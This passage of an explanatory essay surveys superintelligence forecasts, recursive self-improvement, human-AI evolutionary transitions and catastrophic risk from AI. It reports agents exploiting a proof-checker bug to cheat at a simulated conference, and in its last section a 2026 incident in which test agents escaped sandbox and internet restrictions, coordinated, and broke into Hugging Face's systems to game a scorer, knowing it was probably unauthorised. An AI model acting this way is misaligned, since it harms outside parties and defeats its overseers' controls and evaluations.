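| Groups of agents | Many human-level systems work together as one organisation | How well large groups of AI systems can coordinate |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems do more and more of the research on better AI | Whether progress explodes or tapers off, with no precedent to go by |

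Running many copies of a human-level AI system might be enough to produce superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person. If there were a billion copies, each much faster than a human, it would be hard to deny that the whole was superintelligent. The copies would also have advantages over a human workforce. For example, an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

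In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think the group pathway is the likely one, and that a single mind will almost certainly not bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence. They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy made humanity more capable by connecting people, without improving individual brains. They also found that models which reason before answering tend to simulate a debate between several points of view, and that strengthening this debate made the models more accurate. This is good evidence that cooperation can make AI more capable, but it does not rule out fast self-improvement, since a group of AI agents could also do AI research.

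Genewein and colleagues take a similarly broad view of self-improvement. Besides writing better code for the next system, AI can produce proofs, tools and other data that the next system learns from. AlphaZero improved at chess in this way while its design stayed the same. Groups of agents could also specialise and use the time they save to make further improvements. Developers already use AI to write research code and generate training data, so weak forms of some of these feedback loops already exist.

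### What could slow the loop down

Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. This severely limits human research, because training a researcher takes years. A company with human-level AI researchers could increase their number eighteenfold within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that the difficulty of finding ideas may slow progress only slightly once AI can do research. That seems too optimistic if the number of AI researchers has to keep growing eighteenfold while the amount of hardware does not.

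More researchers would not make experiments finish sooner, because AI researchers would still have to run ever larger training experiments and wait for the results. Making better chips also requires factories, and energy and money could run out. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. But better AI might choose experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, and companies could use the revenue from better AI to buy more hardware. This hardware feedback loop would be slower than the one in software because it runs through the economy.

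In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the assumption that acceleration would last. Showing that AI can improve itself a few times is much easier than showing that the improvements would keep coming faster over many rounds, as the most dramatic predictions require. Genewein and colleagues agree that this is a strong assumption, and they expect growth in any finite system to level off eventually, though nobody knows where. Even if growth stopped after five doublings, software would be 32 times more efficient.

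Cunningham and colleagues show how such a burst could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other process. The researchers expect AI to help most with tasks where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model.

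AI progress could speed up in a few fields while the rest of the economy changed little, because AI needs only the skills useful in AI research to speed up its own development. Better coding and mathematics might sustain this feedback loop for some time without making AI much better at running a company or treating patients.

Evaluation could also become a bottleneck. Self-improvement depends on identifying which changes are improvements, and tests become unreliable when very capable systems search for ways to score well. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged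 a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, the same kind of mistake could carry over into the next generation of models.

Running out of human-written text is another possible limit, although AI systems can also learn from simulations and from their own work. A deeper worry is that systems trained on human ideas may not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could have reached general relativity. Klainerman similarly argues that today's systems improve at goals people give them, and that nobody has explained what goal would have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. These arguments give strong reason to doubt that a loop of AI improving AI would automatically reach every scientific breakthrough. They are a weaker argument against acceleration in AI itself, because Genewein and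 colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains there to many small changes and few to breakthroughs.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed account of such a loop is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI makes its research 50% faster in early 2026. By early 2027 the AI is better at coding than any person, and later that year it takes over the research. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which competing countries race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which developers slow down and keep control.

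In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario AI 2027. It found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of the end of 2027. This is only a rough guide, because most of the speed in AI 2027 comes from a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, that had barely begun in 2025. The grading could therefore test the scenario's account of ordinary progress, but not whether research would take off once AI ran it. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI for August 2026, significant but less than twofold, is compatible with the modest one the scenario describes for that year, but it doesn't show whether a much larger one would follow.

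### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even without an accelerating software loop. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

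Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it can run ten times as many systems. AI's contribution is still small, so this growth has little effect on total research effort. But once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, the total would start to grow at something like AI's rate.

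New ideas would still get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel would sometimes duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even if slow experiments raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, that growth would be about a thousand times what is needed.

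This large margin makes the argument robust to errors in the growth rates. The argument depends much more on its main assumption, that AI will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely within two decades. If AI remained poor at choosing questions or recognising a good result, running ten million times as many copies would mostly produce more work for people to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that the historical relationship between effort and progress would hold far outside the range anyone has measured, and that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

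The claim is also about average progress across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. Such a decade would change daily life much less than the last hundred years did, because those years also brought antibiotics, cheap electricity and jet travel. To match that effect, AI would have to speed up experiments and construction as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to do this eventually, but they think industry would accelerate more gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first robots.

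## Could AI be comparable to the emergence of multicellular life?

A century of invention squeezed into ten years would still be an event in human history. Some writers compare AI with a much older event, the emergence of multicellular life, which would put it at level 10 on Silver's scale. The comparison can mean two things, and either could be true without the other. Writers may mean that AI would begin a new kind of evolution and matter as much as almost anything since life began. Or they may mean that people and AI would become parts of a larger individual, as cells became parts of a body.

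### How cells became organisms

A bacterium can live and reproduce on its own, but a skin cell depends on the body around it and dies with it. Multicellular life usually began when cells stayed together after dividing. In some lineages, separate cells gathered into a clump instead, as the slime mould *Dictyostelium* still does. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (Madhani and Nejad Kourki, 2024) points out that this step is easy and that researchers have reproduced it in the laboratory with several kinds of organism.

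Keeping the group together is harder. Cooperation uses up a cell's resources, so a cell that takes the benefits and puts all its own resources into dividing will leave more descendants than its neighbours. If such cheats spread, the group collapses. Organisms have several defences against this. Nearly all begin life as a single cell, so the cells of one body carry almost the same genes and gain little by competing. Madhani and Nejad Kourki suspect that this began as a by-product of sexual reproduction, which needs a single-cell stage. Some organisms also suppress cells that stop cooperating. Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in development, which keeps a mutation in the liver from reaching the next generation. Cancer occurs when these defences fail and mutant cells keep dividing despite signals to stop, harming the body.

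Once conflict between cells was under control, they could share out the work, and many became simpler as they specialised. A mature human red blood cell, for example, has no nucleus and cannot divide. The genes that produced it reach the next generation only if the person has children.

Multicellularity, broadly defined, evolved up to 45 times. Complex multicellular life, with several levels of organisation such as tissues and organs, evolved at most 11 times, and biologists agree on only two of these cases, animals and plants. The lineage that led to land plants became multicellular about a billion years ago, and fossils of branching algae from northern China are roughly as old. Animals first appear in the fossil record less than 600 million years ago.

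If these counts are right, at least three quarters of the lineages that became multicellular stayed simple. Forming a larger unit was usually a minor event in the history of life, and it transformed the planet only in the few lineages that became complex. People and AI could therefore form some kind of larger unit without causing a level-10 change.

### Why biologists shortened the list of major transitions

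In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included multicellularity in a short list of major evolutionary transitions. In these transitions, they argued, units that used to reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and new ways of storing and passing on information evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, or about one every 500 million years.

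*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) notes that the two marks often occur together, but not always. Language gave people a powerful new way to pass on information, yet people still have their own children. Many biologists now prefer to study only transitions in individuality, in which the units no longer reproduce independently, and this removes sex and language from the list. The cases nobody disputes are the first primitive cells, the complex cell with a nucleus, multicellular organisms, and insect colonies with sterile workers.

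The shorter list is more coherent because every event on it poses the same problem of how natural selection came to act on a group as a unit. But the list doesn't rank events by importance. It includes termite colonies and leaves out language, though few people would say that language mattered less to the planet.

AI could qualify for the 1995 list by becoming a new way to store and pass on information. It could qualify for the shorter list only if people and AI started reproducing as a unit, which is a much harder condition to meet.

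### A new kind of evolution

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the largest claims of this kind in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, he divided the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to the conquest of the whole universe. In his account, growing computing power leads to an irreversible turning point along the way.

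*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. It contrasts a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy and what counts as success, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread in an open environment and selection happens without anyone choosing. Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, warns of a new transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, his institute in Hungary. His claim is about the size of the change, because the AI he describes is a rival to people and does not combine with them into one organism.

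AI could also evolve much faster than living things. An AI system can start with everything its predecessor learned, whereas a blacksmith's daughter has to learn to forge iron herself. Its makers, or the system itself, can also design improvements instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. Genewein and colleagues list several related advantages of digital over biological intelligence.

| | People | AI systems |
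|---|---|---|
| Copying | A child receives a mixture of its parents' genes and none of their memories | A copy can be exact and include everything the system has learned |
| Sharing experience | Speech, writing and practice, all of them slow | Systems of the same design can exchange what they learn directly |
| Speed | The brain sets the pace | More computing power speeds up thinking, and a system can pause for any length of time |
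| Memory | Limited, and hard to expand | Can hold large parts of the internet |
| Hardware | One body for life | A system can move to a new computer, or run on several at once |

All these advantages grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues think the culture of advanced AI systems could eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people have to compress what they know into words and others have to reconstruct it. They also mention some drawbacks. Brains may use less energy, since analogue computation could in principle be more efficient. A system that replays another's experience may not learn which actions caused which results. And the slowness of speech may help people by forcing them to form compact ideas about the world that a machine with unlimited bandwidth might never need.

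The list gives good reasons to think that AI handles information in a new way, but weaker reasons to think that it will evolve by itself. Natural selection needs variation, and a million exact copies are only one variant. New variants come mostly from further training and redesign, which AI companies direct.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is one of the main critics of the evolvable-AI argument. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on the same question, compares AI development to domestication. Dogs vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but breeders have chosen which dogs have puppies, often favoring friendly ones. On this view, even a fiercely competitive market would not necessarily produce selfish AI, because customers can select for obedience.

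Domestication fairly describes how companies develop AI today, but people do not always select the trait they intend to. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise, so over many generations the surviving grass came to look like rice. Similarly, developers who discard every system that misbehaves in a test might end up with systems that are good at passing tests.

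The dispute is mostly about how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. *The Selfish Machine* also accepts that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Neither side can settle the question without a way to tell when AI has gone from being bred under human control to evolving outside it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable test of how far an AI model and the software around it can evolve.

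### People and AI as one individual

The complex cell is a closer precedent than multicellular life for a merger between people and AI. It formed when two unrelated microbes joined, and one of them became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy. Biologists call this kind of transition egalitarian because the units that join are different kinds of thing, as people and AI are. The transition to multicellular life was fraternal, meaning that the units were relatives, like the cells of an animal.

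Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers both types. He thinks a fraternal transition, in which human societies become something like beehives, is extremely unlikely. Unlike beehives, which produce new beehives that resemble them, societies do not have offspring. Only draconian rules about who may join which group and who may have children with whom could make societies act as if they did. A true human hive would also need a small breeding caste, which he calls "truly horrific".

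He expects an egalitarian transition to be much easier, because the partners don't need to be able to reproduce as a unit at the start. Their surroundings can supply that ability, which he calls ecological scaffolding. Suppose bacteria in a pond can form floating mats only around reeds, and each mat eventually sinks. Cells from a surviving mat then drift to the empty reed and start a new one. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, only because of where the reeds stand. Selection then favours cells that make longer-lasting mats, and the mats may come to depend less on the reeds.

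Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Researchers put mixtures of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green took over everywhere because green cells grew slightly faster. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the mixture survived through all 35 rounds because selection on whole communities outweighed the green cells' faster growth.

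The next step would be for the bacteria to evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable. Suppose every community has ten offspring, and a typical community passes its colour on to one of them, but a mutation raises this to five. After three generations, the typical community has one descendant in an unbroken line of the right colour, and the mutant community has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Reliable inheritance can therefore evolve quickly once something outside the group has started the process. But experimenters imposed the selection here, so although the result shows that scaffolding works, we can't infer from it that anyone will build the equivalent for people and AI.

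For people, the scaffold could be a law or custom. Rainey imagines a society in which everyone has a personal AI device and parents must copy its contents to the devices they give their children. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. If some pairs had more children because of how person and device worked together, natural selection would act on the pairs, even though AI was not part of human genes. Unlike an inherited hammer, the device would learn from its owner and respond, which Rainey thinks would let people and AI adapt to each other far more quickly.

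Rainey and Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, they see early signs of it in how AI influences people's choice of partners and careers, how people train AI that then shapes their behaviour, and how people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In one possible future, people would provide energy and reproduction while AI managed information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI might act "not as a separate agent, but as a core architectural element" of the new individual.

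### Three routes to a merger

Rainey and Hochberg's examples are evidence of influence and dependence, neither of which makes two things one organism. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) makes this distinction more clearly. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people, instead of joining from outside. The contagious cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils are a partial precedent. They began as an animal's own cells and became separate lineages that now evolve by themselves. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might go further and become part of a larger individual.

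| Route | What happens | Does the partnership reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | AI persists and improves through retraining but has no offspring | No, though AI changes the conditions in which people evolve |
| Reproducing AI | AI systems form their own evolving lineages and pair up with people | It could, as in a symbiosis between two species |
| Inherited AI | Parents reliably pass AI systems on to their children | Yes, which makes this the clearest candidate |

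Today's language models fit only the route of lasting infrastructure, which does not by itself produce a new individual. But Rainey suggests that existing social structures, such as businesses, may already provide conditions in which one could develop. Companies compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff around it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best.

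Evans and colleagues also describe AI as the next major transition, but they focus on groups that think together rather than groups that reproduce together. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. In that sense, the system was more intelligent than he was. AI agents can already split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results, and Evans and colleagues expect people to work with them in mixed teams they call centaurs. A person might join and leave several such teams in a day, whereas a liver cell can't move between bodies. Their argument therefore fits the 1995 list, which includes language, much better than the list of transitions in individuality.

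Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human and an AI could also become an evolutionary individual, evolving together without having a single mind.

### How close people and AI are today

The table sets the conditions for a transition in individuality against the present relationship between people and AI.

| Condition | In animals | People and AI today |
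|---|---|---|
| Variation | Animals differ from one another | Partly met: personal data and settings differ, but millions of people use the same few models |
| Reproduction as a unit | Animals produce new animals | Not met: people have children and companies copy models, but separately |
| Inheritance | Offspring resemble their parents | Barely met: some parents pass on devices, apps and subscriptions |
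| Selection on the whole | Animals that work well as a whole leave more offspring | No clear evidence |
| Dependence that cannot be undone | Most cells cannot return to life on their own | One-sided: AI cannot yet do without people, but people can still do without AI |

AI does not reproduce itself, but this common objection does not rule out the comparison, because a mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside its cell either. Rainey's scenario needs only a reliable rule that gives each new person a copy of the parents' AI, and no such rule exists today. A child who gets an AI system now usually gets a company's latest release, which resembles other children's systems more than it resembles anything the parents used ten years earlier. Each time a company replaces its model, it weakens whatever inheritance there was. Personal data could still pass from parent to child, but this would preserve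 much less than a genome does.

Selection on the pair would also be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take almost 900 years. AI can change within months, but the pair cannot evolve faster than its slower member reproduces. Businesses are a partial exception, since a successful company could open several new sites in a year.

Dependence is the condition that people and AI could meet soonest, but it is also the weakest evidence of a transition. Modern cities could not survive long without electricity, yet a city and its power stations do not form an organism. AI could become as hard to give up as electricity while people and AI systems still reproduced separately.

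### Whether the past can predict another transition

The hundreds of millions of years that major transitions seem to need do not rule out a new one this century, because much of that time may have been spent waiting for suitable conditions. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the view that key steps such as the complex cell took so long because they were very improbable. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for these steps, and that life took each one after conditions had changed. They offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved the older view. If they are right, we can infer little from the long gaps about how quickly a transition can happen once conditions allow it. Those conditions did not include computers, though, so while the argument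 removes one objection to the idea of a merger with AI, it is not evidence that one will happen.

The history of life can't give us a probability either, because biologists know about the partnerships that became organisms but not how many others began and then failed. Even for humans without AI, the evidence is disputed. Some researchers argue that people went through a transition in individuality when they settled down to farm, while the biologist Daniel McShea gives four reasons to think that no such transition has happened or will happen soon. Carmel and colleagues, who introduced a collection of papers on the question, call the field "still largely speculative".

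The biology is more useful for deciding what to watch for. A law or business practice that passed particular AI systems from parent to child, or from one company to its offshoots, would be a sign of a transition, but an increase in chatbot users would not, however large.

### What people might lose

In every known transition in individuality, the parts lost autonomy. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and in an animal, only the few cells that become eggs or sperm can pass their genes to the next generation. The parts also tend to become simpler. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains that although an intelligent part may be more useful to the whole, a simple one is easier to control.

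Creating AI would not guarantee that people stay in control of it. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that selection on a human-AI partnership would likewise not depend on where each part came from. Control would go to whichever part was better at coordinating the whole, and that might be the AI. People could then be essential to the partnership, as mitochondria are to the cell, but have little control over it.

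Hochberg is less worried, calling such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. This is true of the larger organisms, but it offers little reassurance to people who would become parts of one. Unlike a mitochondrion, a person has plans for their life that the larger organism could frustrate. A human-AI organism could be stable and successful while its human members had no real choice about their work, their partners or whether to have children.

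People could lose much of this autonomy without any transition. In Rainey's example of businesses built around AI, employers would hire and keep the people who complied with the system's decisions. This could happen long before such businesses had anything like offspring. The next section discusses a similar process, called gradual disempowerment. Governments or religious groups could also decide what children's AI systems contained and use them to steer behaviour. Rainey doubts that the information passed on could ever be free of outside influence.

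People propose different safeguards depending on which comparison they have in mind. Müller and colleagues fear a rival that evolves by itself, so they want humans to have complete, centralised control over the copying of AI systems. Evans and colleagues expect mixed societies of people and AI, and they recommend institutions in which no single intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself. These proposals could conflict, because whoever had complete control over copying would hold the kind of concentrated power that Evans and colleagues want to divide.

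## What would make a very large change good or catastrophic?

Who controls AI matters so much because the same abilities could do great good or great harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes what could go right in one long essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and what could go wrong in another, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Both essays assume the same "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

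### The best case

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would bring, in 5 to 10 years, the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Few people make these discoveries, and the same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists also tend to make them long after they become possible. They had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Millions of AI researchers could look for many such connections at once.

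If this works, Amodei thinks medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. This is the weakest item on his list, because the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, and he concedes that slowing ageing would require different treatments. It would also take more than ten years to confirm that people were living to 150.

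Besides the slow experiments, laws and habits discussed earlier, Amodei expects missing data and unpredictability to limit what intelligence can achieve. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even with enormous computing power, people can predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. The laws of physics also set absolute limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because researchers would still need several rounds of experiments.

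Amodei is more optimistic than Narayanan about clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The COVID vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. This is a good reason to expect faster proof of benefits, but some side effects would still take years to appear.

### Who would receive the gains

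Amodei is less confident that everyone would benefit. Average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many existing treatments do not reach the poorest countries. He hopes about half of the health benefits from AI could reach those countries within 5 to 10 years. Health campaigns have eradicated smallpox, and some new treatments would be easier to distribute than old ones. A one-time malaria vaccine, for instance, would be much simpler to deliver than treatment for every infection.

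Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year. Ten years at that rate would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output from $2,000 to about $12,000 per person if the population stayed the same. At 10% a year, which several East Asian economies managed for decades, it would reach only about $5,200. He adds that automation could make it harder for countries to industrialise, since many countries grew rich by employing cheap labour in factories.

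Even in rich countries, people may eventually be unable to earn a living by working. Amodei expects them to keep their jobs for a while because they will do the parts of each job that AI cannot. But in the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economic system will stop making sense. He says nobody has yet worked out a good answer, though he mentions a universal basic income as part of one. Without paid work, most people's income would depend on what governments or the owners of AI decided to give them.

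He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. The best case therefore combines two predictions, one medical and one political. The medical one follows fairly directly from having very capable AI that does what people want, while the political one also requires people to win a series of struggles that AI could make harder.

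### Severe harm and permanent harm

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but people could also survive such a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation's direction. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

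Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster from which the world takes ten years to recover. Over the centuries, people would spend about a tenth of their time recovering and the rest living normally. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster with no recovery. The chance of getting through a century without one is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and the chance of getting through five centuries is less than 1%. A small risk of permanent loss adds up in a way that a small risk of temporary loss does not.

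People can also learn from a disaster they survive. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. That method fails if people cannot recover from the first serious mistake. A permanent loss may cause less suffering at the time than a disaster people can recover from. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be far more terrible to live through than a permanent loss of influence that left people comfortable, but the survivors' descendants could rebuild and choose a different future.

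AI might cause a catastrophe in four main ways. People could lose control of AI systems, criminals or terrorists could use AI to do enormous damage, a small group could use it to seize power, or people could gradually lose their influence without anyone seizing it.

### Losing control of AI systems

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a system until it behaves well by some measure, rather than writing its goals directly, so it could behave well in training while pursuing something other than what they wanted. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable system with the wrong goal would often have a reason to seek power, because money, computers and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. He compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean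 up, but a misaligned AI system might actively try to spread and to outwit the people containing it. It might also behave well for years until it could get away with behaving badly.

Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that this would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

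| Condition | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
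| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The result is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the less certain conditions. Raising the probability that alignment is the harder path from 40% to 80% brings the result to about 10%. Doubling the probability of the fifth condition as well brings it to about 21%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the conditions, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

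Long chains of probabilities can also mislead. People rarely give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but splitting each step into two at 80% gives only 7%. People may also estimate the later steps without properly imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, much of what people now believe about their ability to control it would have turned out wrong. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps didn't, which makes the total a lower limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy".

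Carlsmith discusses all these problems himself. He points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, although he was already used to thinking in six. Some of his other doubts suggest that his estimate may be too high, since very specific stories about the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. The table is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for choosing a probability.

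People might also notice the problem and fix it. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or if safer systems were more expensive or less capable and competitors refused to use them.

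The claim that AI would seek power is also less certain than it may sound. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open. Critics including Thorstad reply that the result depends on which goals are assumed to be likely, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concedes this. Training does not pick goals at random, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often real systems will seek power.

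### From near certainty to disbelief

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. In their view, developers train AI systems without understanding what happens inside them, so a system's goals will almost certainly differ from those its developers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. They also argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would need the resources that people live on, and that developers would have to get its goals right the first time because it could defeat any attempt to correct it.

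Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure. Timing explains little of the gap, since Carlsmith's original estimate would rise only from 5% to about 8% if developers were certain to be able to build the systems he describes. Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that training doesn't guarantee what goals a system will have. But their near certainty also depends on the claim that nothing developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and there is little evidence for that.

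At the other extreme, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He compares the problem with making life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the parts of a cell but can't make the parts sustain one another. Similarly, AI can already improve pieces of its own software, but that is very different from sustaining the whole process. The comparison is a good reason not to assume runaway self-improvement, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it, because companies could build dangerous systems themselves through ordinary research.

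Forecasters' estimates lie almost everywhere between these positions, as the next section shows.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

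METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents already had a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it. OpenAI explains that its version of the scorer did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

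Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during the training of the model mainly responsible, and that the training process then rewarded them. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was probably unauthorised but carried on.

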